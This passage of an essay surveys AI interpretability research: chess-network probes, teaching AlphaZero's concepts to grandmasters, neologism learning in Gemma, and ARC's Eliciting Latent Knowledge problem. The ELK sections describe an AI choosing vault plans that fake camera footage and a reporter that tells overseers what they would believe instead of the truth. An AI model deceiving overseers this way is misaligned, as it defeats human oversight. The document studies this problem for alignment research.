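The probes were trained on pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The two methods' scores aren't quite comparable, however. A concept vector has no cut-off between yes and no, so it apparently succeeds whenever it ranks the position with the concept above the other one in the pair. This is easier than classifying each position by itself. If the scores of positions with and without the concept formed bell curves of equal width, a direction that classified 77% of positions correctly would rank about 85% of pairs correctly.

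A third probe, a small neural network that took in every token, was less accurate on standard positions, at 57–67%.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their own results show a smaller average fall of 7.6 percentage points across the six concepts and three probes, with a range of 1.5 to 11.7. Accuracy with the two probes in the table stays well above chance on positions with unfamiliar set-ups.

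Some of the fall may also come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions. A probe may have relied on a cue that accompanies knight outposts in standard chess but not in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. When the researchers trained the probes on Chess960 positions instead, the neural probe improved on all six concepts and logistic regression got worse on all six. These opposite results would be hard to explain if the network simply failed to recognise the concepts in Chess960.

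### Why accuracy falls in the deeper layers

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. (Ruoss and colleagues give the network 16 layers, while Lomasov and colleagues count 18.) Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but was typically only 50–65% by layer 15. On the scale McGrath and colleagues used, this is a fall from 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

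This may be true, since most of the patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's later layers without using labels remain unexplained. But these probes tested only for human concepts, so they can't show what replaced them, and accuracy could have fallen for several other reasons.

The network may still hold the information in a form that the probe can't use. McGrath and colleagues raised this possibility for the concepts that faded in AlphaZero, since a linear probe misses anything encoded in a more complicated way. The information might also be in the activations of other tokens, which two of Lomasov and colleagues' probes didn't use.

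Their neural probe did cover the other tokens, and its accuracy also fell with depth, but this is weak evidence that the information was missing. The probe combined the tokens using a single set of weights, so it couldn't take one feature from one square and a different feature from another. It also did worse than logistic regression on every concept in standard chess, although with suitable weights it could have reproduced any logistic regression on the move token. Its low scores must therefore come at least partly from the way it was trained, or from too little data.

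Alternatively, the network may have used the information and then dropped it. The move token's activations start out representing a move, but by the end they have to provide an estimate of the chance of winning. Once the network has taken a knight outpost into account, it may not need to represent the outpost separately. This explanation doesn't require the network to use alien concepts, since any beginner can understand a chance of winning.

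The move token could also have inflated the early layers' scores. Lomasov and colleagues recorded activations for the move that the network preferred. If a position illustrates "advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns" and the preferred move pushes the g-pawn, a probe could guess the label from the move without any information about the position. Consistent with this, on standard positions all three probes scored higher on the four concepts that name a pawn or a knight than on centre control and open files, which could involve almost any piece. Training a probe on the move alone would show how much of the 85% the move explains.

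Another network also provides evidence against assuming that deeper layers hold less familiar concepts. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, which learns from its own games as AlphaZero did. They worked out which moves each layer would choose if the network stopped there, and checked how those moves changed Stockfish 8's scores. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Playing strength also rose most in the late layers, from a rating of 1117 at layer 11 to 2268 for the full network.

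Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It solved 92.4% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 88.6%, and random changes of the same kind helped much less. Human concepts were therefore still useful for describing and even altering what the late layers did. However, these concepts describe how the layers rank moves rather than everything they represent, and Sandmann and colleagues expect the network also has features that don't match Stockfish's terms.

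The Chess960 dataset is small, which limits the conclusions it can support. If a probe scores 75% on 40 positions with a concept and 40 without, the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, which is more than the average drop in accuracy from standard chess to Chess960. With 30,000 test positions, as in most of the AlphaZero study, the margin would be about half a point. Forty examples are also very few for fitting a probe to 1,024 activations per token. In one Chess960 test, accuracy for central pawn play fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15, but a score below chance is more likely to reflect noise or a badly fitted probe than a change in the network's concepts.

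The study gives fair evidence that simple probes on the move token become less accurate with depth, because the decline appeared for most concepts and with every method. To find out why, researchers could use rules like the one for isolated pawns to label hundreds of thousands of Chess960 positions. They could then train more flexible probes on all the tokens, with an untrained network for comparison, and check whether changing the relevant activations changes the network's evaluation. If these methods also failed to detect a concept in a layer, it would be reasonable to conclude that the layer doesn't represent it. To show that an unfamiliar concept had replaced it, researchers would still have to extract that concept and explain it to a person.

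## Teaching AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that nobody had labelled and teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), uses $M$ for a machine's knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge. Probing for human concepts explores the overlap, $M \cap H$. Schut and colleagues looked for $M - H$, the machine's knowledge that people lack.

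The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, with move 37 of their second game. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, says that people can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, with pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it. Someone who had the concept behind the move would know when to play a similar one.

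### Finding a concept without labels

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. Like researchers who train linear probes, they assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. Nobody can label positions for a concept that people don't have, so Schut and colleagues use AlphaZero's choices in place of labels.

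AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to the others it explores. If a concept is the reason for that preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a worse one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a worse line. The researchers looked for the vector $v$ that solves

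$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the line and $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $v$. Keeping this sum small makes $v$ sparse, as the penalty did for the AlphaZero probes. For a plan whose purpose is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those might be arbitrary.

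Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the preferred line's activations minus the worse line's were $(0.5, -0.2)$ after one move and $(0.3, 0.4)$ after two. A vector with positive weight on only the first activation satisfies both inequalities, but one with positive weight on only the second fails after the first move. A vector of zeros also satisfies both, so the method needs to require some minimum gap between the two sides to work.

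To narrow the possibilities further, the researchers added worse lines that leave the preferred one at a later move $j$:

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}.$$

They set $\tilde{T} = T - 5$ so that every worse line still had some depth. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the smallest solution. But a ten-move line gives at most about 60 inequalities, and one of the layers they used has 16,384 activations. A great many vectors will satisfy so few inequalities, and the smallest may describe only the position it came from.

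Two choices made the search more likely to find something new. The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, so the difference between the versions was something AlphaZero had learned late in training. They also concentrated on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. At layer 19, for example, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions and those from grandmasters' games 7,857. The researchers treat the number of dimensions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, so the difference of about 5% is only weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack.

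### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Most of the vectors found this way were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector $v$, they collected prototypes, which are positions where $v$ satisfies the inequalities for AlphaZero's preferred line. They then chose as the student the latest version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

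They also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a much stronger player might help. The student that studied prototypes improved faster on unseen prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played these positions as well as a version trained by self-play for between 10,000 and 250,000 steps. But it also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions did. The prototypes were apparently better teaching material in general, so not all of the improvement was specific to one concept.

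This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The other compared each surviving vector with human and AlphaZero games. From the activations in each set of games, the researchers calculated a list of basis vectors, $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. They tried to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ vectors of each list and took the difference between the errors:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2 .$$

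A positive score means that the concept can be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

"Novel" here means that a direction fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. An idea could therefore score as novel even if grandmasters understand it, because they might rarely reach positions that call for it. A high score makes it more likely that a concept is in $M - H$, but only testing people can show whether they already have it.

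In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that such labels oversimplify.

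### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint by the chess site Lichess, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four are current or former world champions in some form of the game. Kramnik also co-wrote the earlier probing study, so at least one of them already knew AlphaZero's play well.

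Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a move in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

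| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it, and each of them improved. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15, a small discrepancy.

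Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The gain may still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and as a proof of concept.

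### Why the scores rose

The study had no control group, such as players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Dividing the puzzles randomly prevented a systematic difference in difficulty between the tests, although one could still have been easier by chance. Players could also have improved through practice with this kind of puzzle, or through what Schut and colleagues call priming. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero rejects the natural move, a player may simply start looking for stranger moves.

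They reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so they are less likely to need such a hint. This is plausible, but the first player found none of AlphaZero's 12 moves before the lesson. Such a player could gain a lot just by learning that the natural move was usually wrong.

The experiment with student networks had the kind of control that the human study lacked, and it found some general improvement. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could check for the same effect without recruiting more players, by also testing each one on puzzles from another player's set. If scores rose as much on concepts a player hadn't studied, the lesson would have taught something about AlphaZero's style rather than the concepts themselves.

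The Lichess post also raises doubt about whether the grandmasters lacked a concept in the first place. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This reaches the same position as the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. Four moves later, White can sacrifice the queen, worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, worth 6 together. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it is still on h7.

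Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness like this is an old idea. The blog's author thinks that strong players often know the idea and see how it might apply, but miss a critical move in one of the variations. If so, the grandmaster missed AlphaZero's move because AlphaZero calculates better, and there was no new concept to teach.

This may well explain some of the mistakes in the first phase. It explains the improvement less convincingly, because grandmasters don't get better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions. They could, however, have started to calculate moves they would previously have dismissed. This is close to what a concept does for an expert, since de Groot's masters also stood out for the moves they considered. One could separate the two explanations by asking whether a player who missed AlphaZero's move had considered and rejected it or had never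 thought of it. The researchers asked the players to summarise their thinking and published some of the comments, but withheld individual solutions for privacy.

### A concept without a name

Schut and colleagues give a second puzzle for the same concept as the bishop move. White moves the queen to d2 and, after long preparation, pushes a pawn to b4, away from the white king on b1. The push opens the position but makes the king less safe. The grandmaster who had missed the move understood it afterwards and explained several of its purposes, but still called the pawn push "not natural".

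It is hard to see what the two puzzles have in common, and several readers in the Lichess discussion of the post said they couldn't find a theme. One asked whether something that nobody can articulate is a concept at all, or "just sort of a random amalgamation of information" in AlphaZero's weights. Another quoted the preprint's description, in which the plans improve the player's own pieces, restrict the opponent's and exploit tactical weaknesses, and thought it too broad for a simple name. That description would fit a large share of good chess moves.

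Schut and colleagues agree that the common element isn't immediately clear. They argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because existing words express existing ideas, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. As a starting point, they built a graph of how the new vectors relate to vectors for known concepts. The graph links this concept to White's space advantage and to recapturing, but doesn't define it. Similarly, a person could learn that an isolated pawn has something to do with weakness and still be unable to find one.

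The prototypes may also have less in common than the word "concept" suggests. Two positions count as prototypes of the same concept if one vector satisfies the inequalities in both, but this doesn't guarantee a similarity that a person would notice. Training the student networks on some prototypes helped them with others, which is some evidence against pure coincidence. The evidence from people is weaker, as the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

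Even if the improvement was real and specific to the concepts, it shows only that people can learn a concept from examples without anyone stating it in words. A grandmaster who learned from AlphaZero's solutions may be able to judge a position without being able to define what makes it special, whereas the beginner who learned the definition of an isolated pawn could recognise one but not judge it. A move that AlphaZero chose can't be a mistranslation of its choice, and Kim says the researchers deliberately showed only moves to avoid the ways explanations can fail.

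But it doesn't give an overseer a claim to check either. If an adviser says that White is better because Black's pawn has moved to h6, anyone with a chess program can put the pawn back and see whether the evaluation changes. Someone who has only a feeling for the right move can't test it this way, or explain to a colleague why a plan should go ahead.

The scoring adds to the problem, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched what AlphaZero played. This does little harm in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than the grandmasters and game results provide an independent check. But suppose the owner of the diamond studied which security plans an AI system had preferred and which it had rejected. The owner would get better at predicting the system's preferences. If the system preferred plans that left a convincing picture on the camera, the owner might learn to prefer them too.

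The method also depends on exceptional pupils. Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players because they expected the concepts to be just within such players' reach. Even so, Kim says there were concepts that none of them learned. An overseer who knows far less than the system would probably need more than a few worked examples.

### "Jeong" and the case for new words

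Kim's preferred remedy is to expand the listener's vocabulary. In her talk, she gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", which she describes as less than love but a little more than liking. It is never romantic, and it grows only over time. She says her audience would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand the word properly.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) defines the same word as affection that only develops over time and sometimes mixes love and hate. Someone who had heard only Kim's spoken description might not have expected the hate. Both accounts are in plain English, and each leaves something out. An English speaker who wants to know more can ask people who speak both languages and compare their answers. This isn't possible with AlphaZero, because nobody grew up with both its concepts and human ones.

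Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. They compare this with chess players' use of shared words such as "fork" and "pin", which make their discussions far shorter. A useful word also leaves out most of the detail, so that it applies in many situations. They add that a new word guards against wishful thinking. If researchers find an activation that tracks whether a text is positive and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human concept. Calling it "sentiment$_M$" would remind them that it probably doesn't. A separate name might also have helped with the probe that was supposed to reproduce Stockfish's total score but seemed to allow for captures about to happen.

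One objection to coining new words is that a long description in existing words would serve as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist for any concept. They reply that conversation would be very difficult if people had to describe a house whenever they mentioned one, and that without the word they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good answer on length, but a person can read a long description and compare it with the facts, while a new word means nothing to people until they learn how to use it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and that neologisms don't solve the problem of making explanations faithful to the model.

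They also tried the idea on language models. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$, kept every other number in the model fixed, and adjusted only $E_w$ to solve

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a request that contains the new word, $y_c$ is a response with the desired property, and $y_r$ is one without it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give $y_c$ and less likely to give $y_r$. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

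Most of their experiments taught human concepts to a model. For example, they asked Google's Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance. Gemma's guesses became much more varied when the request included a new word for diversity.

Only one experiment conveyed a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained a word, "good$_M$", on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma answered a request for an "extremely good$_M$" tiramisu recipe in rich, effusive language, but refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was "extremely not good$_M$". A person could infer that Gemma gives higher scores to effusive writing and lower scores to refusals. The effect was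 modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 for the two kinds of response. The researchers might have learned as much by reading the best and worst responses.

### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) took the idea further by asking the model to define the new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma, using 700 questions per concept and three responses per question. They measured each word's effect on the responses to 100 new questions, on a scale where 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

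Next they asked Gemma, which had never been given a definition of the new words, to describe them and give synonyms. They checked each answer by putting it into the request in place of the new word and measuring its effect on the responses, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
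| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, even though the training had changed only one embedding and had never linked it to a definition. They failed mainly on the frequent use of "like", which is easy to describe in English if someone notices it.

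A description can score high and still be wrong. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with cut-off sentences or random characters. But the researchers had trained the word on intentionally incorrect responses, which can be complete and coherent. Someone who relied on the description would look for garbled text and might trust a fluent error. The test can't detect this mistake, because a request for incoherent answers will also produce answers that a judge marks as wrong.

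When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma included a stranger one, "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes both models answer more briefly but wouldn't suggest brevity to an English speaker.

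The translation "lack" would mislead an overseer, even though it is a familiar English word and passes a causal test on two models. Hewitt and colleagues could see that it was odd only because they had chosen the concept of single-sentence answers themselves. With a concept from $M - H$, they would have no original meaning to compare it with. Plug-in evaluation measures how a description affects a model, so they would also need to test whether it helps a reader. They could show people the description and pairs of unseen responses, and ask which response in each pair the model gave when the new word was in the request. People who knew only the word "lack" would probably do little better than chance.

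## The diamond in the vault: two reporters that pass the same tests

Hewitt and colleagues knew that "lack" was a poor translation because they had chosen the original concept themselves. An overseer may not know the original concept, and so may be unable to check a translation even when every word of it is familiar. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a camera, other sensors and many actuators, such as trap doors. The owner can watch the camera feed but can't coordinate the actuators against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them.

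### Choosing plans by their footage

The main part of the system is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate examples of predicted footage, a separate model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted footage this model rates highest. The owner has to recognise a good result but doesn't have to understand the actions that lead to it.

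But people rate the footage, not the diamond itself. Suppose that the best genuine defence stops a robber 95% of the time, while another plan plays the camera a recording of the diamond and works 99% of the time. Footage of a safe diamond earns the same rating whether or not it is real, so the search picks the recording. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. A plan that lets him do this scores as well as one that stops him, so he doesn't have to outwit the system.

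More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that sophisticated plans could defeat those too. They also dislike having the owner add sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather use the predictor to find out whether the diamond is still there. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a complicated theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the theft and the false footage. They therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. If the reporter answers no to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

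### Two ways to answer from a Bayes net

To make the reporter's task precise, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Someone who observes a few facts can fix those nodes and calculate probabilities for the rest.

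Suppose the owner's net has three nodes: whether someone has stolen the diamond, whether the camera is showing false footage, and whether the footage shows a diamond. The owner thinks a thief succeeds on one night in 100, that one successful thief in 100 fakes the footage, and that nobody fakes it otherwise. In a million nights there would be 10,000 thefts, 100 of them with false footage. The owner would see a diamond on the screen on 990,100 nights, and the real diamond would be missing on 100 of those. So after seeing a diamond on the screen, the owner should put the probability of a theft at about 1 in 9,900.

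The predictor's net may be far larger, with nodes for anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions, infers the rest, and outputs the predicted footage. In the earlier coordinate example, it assigned a probability of only 0.03 to the diamond being inside the vault, although the predicted footage showed a diamond throughout.

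The direct translator has a function for each node in the human's net that calculates the node's value from some of the predictor's nodes. Here it would report a 3% chance that the diamond is in the vault. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, repeats the owner's calculation, and reports a chance of about 99.99%.

### Where the two reporters agree

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy and easy to spot. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow. The table shows how the two reporters would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" on five nights.

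| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber falls through a trap door | The robber vanishing, then the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | A hand, then a crooked photo | No | No | Yes |
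| The vault's actions corrupt the camera's memory, and a robber takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Both reporters would get a perfect score on the first four nights, and adding a million similar nights wouldn't separate them. They disagree on the last night, but people who saw only the footage would label it "yes". If three such nights were among 10,000 in the training data, the direct translator would score worse than the human simulator, matching 9,997 labels instead of all 10,000. ARC mostly sets labelling errors aside, because the tie on correctly labelled nights is already enough of a problem.

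Follow-up questions don't distinguish the two reporters either. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical language model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but calls this a superstition if someone asks whether it's true. Questioning a human simulator wouldn't expose a contradiction like this, because it would also answer "Is the camera showing what is really there?" with whatever the owner would believe.

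### How ARC judges a proposal

ARC tests ideas on paper with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation where this training might fail, including how the predictor works and how people produce the labels. The builder then says how the reporter should behave in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder can object that the situation is implausible or inconsistent, but if the objection fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

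ARC hopes the game will end with a method that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments. It might instead end with a situation where every method anyone can think of fails, which would cast doubt on whether the problem has a solution.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later invited the public to play the builder. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), describes a very general strategy for the breaker. If the builder trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker can consider a model that gives whatever answers minimise exactly that loss. The human simulator is such a model when the labels are human judgements.

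For a wrong answer to count as a win for the breaker, Christiano and colleagues require that the model understands the question, that the answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. A model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. An unambiguous error has to concern something concrete. For example, "the diamond is still there" is plainly false if a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it, but people could reasonably disagree if someone replaces its atoms one at a time over many years.

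A model's report most clearly contradicts the information it has when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but reports that the event didn't happen. The last night in the table is such a case, because the predictor gets the footage right only by accounting for the corrupted memory.

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on judgement in clear cases like this one. Under its fuller list of criteria, the model's computation must have a feature that reliably tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's predictions. In a thought experiment, the breaker can stipulate that the predictor has such a feature, but in a real network researchers would have to demonstrate it, and a probe alone wouldn't be enough.

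### Better labels

One remedy for bad labels from people who can be fooled is to get labels from someone who can't. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulated this observer would get the answer wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

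The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. The operator found number 9 by ordinary human reasoning, so a good enough simulation of human reasoning will find it too. This reporter would miss the tampering only when the predictor had also failed to recognise it, and then the direct translator would be wrong as well. The new labels therefore still don't distinguish the two reporters.

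The two reporters would give different answers about an attack that no human operator could have planned. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that uses an unfamiliar fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people, so even a person who checked everything they could think of wouldn't check for it.

People could instead learn more physics, using AI assistants to speed up the work. ARC considers assistants trained by methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which try to break tasks into pieces small enough for people to check. These methods may not work, but ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they do and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. The operator could then use everything people had learned to plan attacks and label them correctly.

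The difficulty with this strategy is the amount of computation it could require. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which makes many small adjustments that improve its predictions. People learn by experiment, argument and explanation, and there is no reason to expect these methods to produce the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation. The chess study is further evidence of the difficulty, since some of AlphaZero's concepts were too hard for all four grandmasters.

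ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. If assistants needed ten times those resources to teach people everything the predictor knows, people would have to stop learning long before they caught up. The breaker can then describe a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within ARC's limit. This reporter would match all the labels but miss an attack that relies on something that person hadn't had time to learn.

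This argument depends on how much time and help people have. The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says ARC expects that people could eventually understand the missing facts with enough of either. One commenter asked whether the problem would count as solved if computation were unlimited. Another suggested training the AI to use only concepts that people can understand. A third replied that this might make its predictions worse, so a developer who ignored the restriction would have a better product. The restriction could still work if the loss of accuracy were small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wanted a method that didn't need such an agreement.

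### When the best model has no diamond in it

If gradient descent finds better models than people do, people could adopt what it finds. Imitative generalisation, a proposed method, would search over changes to the human's Bayes net. For each change, a trained model would estimate what people would predict if they adopted it. The search would keep the change that led to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people found improbable. People would then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. Any reporter that relied on people's old understanding would give wrong answers in training.

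This works if the search adds facts about transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the net that best predicts the footage may not have nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict every frame and still be unable to label the answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

The search might also keep a node but change its meaning. Suppose the node is still named "diamond" but is now on whenever the camera is going to show one. People who didn't notice the change would label the last night in the table "yes", with more confidence than before.

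At this point ontology identification becomes the obstacle. When people relied on the operator's labels or on help from assistants, they kept their ordinary concepts, so they always knew what the question meant. Now they have a model that makes excellent predictions, but they don't know how its parts relate to diamonds. They need the map from its concepts to theirs, which the reporter was supposed to learn from their labels. A grandmaster who has learned to choose AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain them is in a slightly similar position, though the grandmaster can still see the pieces.

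ARC thinks the problem may still be solvable, since people might be able to study the model directly and work out how its concepts map onto theirs. But it suspects that better data alone won't be enough, and that training will need to penalise bad reporters for their internal workings as well as their answers.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes contestants' other proposals to improve the data by using a series of increasingly careful overseers, $H(1), H(2), \dots, H(N)$, whose judgements would eventually converge on the truth. A reporter trained on their labels might extrapolate to the truth. But it might learn to imitate an overseer $H(M)$, with $M$ slightly greater than $N$, who would still miss some kinds of tampering. Attaching the overseer's number $n$ to each label would let the reporter learn how judgements change with $n$. However, the reporter would have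 no training examples from beyond $N$, so its answers there would be unreliable.

Other contestants suggested training in a simulation, where the programmers know the diamond's location and can correctly label even undetectable thefts. ARC replied that simulations realistic enough to train a competitive predictor are prohibitively hard to build. If the predictor also trained on real footage, the reporter might translate honestly in simulations but not in the real world. Machine learning could help produce better simulators, but someone would then have to find the diamond inside a learned simulator, which is the same problem.

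### Objections to the test case

No real predictor is likely to be a single large Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that a trained network would probably mix many kinds of reasoning, including rules of thumb. But they argue that Bayes nets are a possible way to reason about at least part of the world, and that an honest reporter for one is easy to describe. It would be odd if a training method worked on a messy network but failed on this simpler case.

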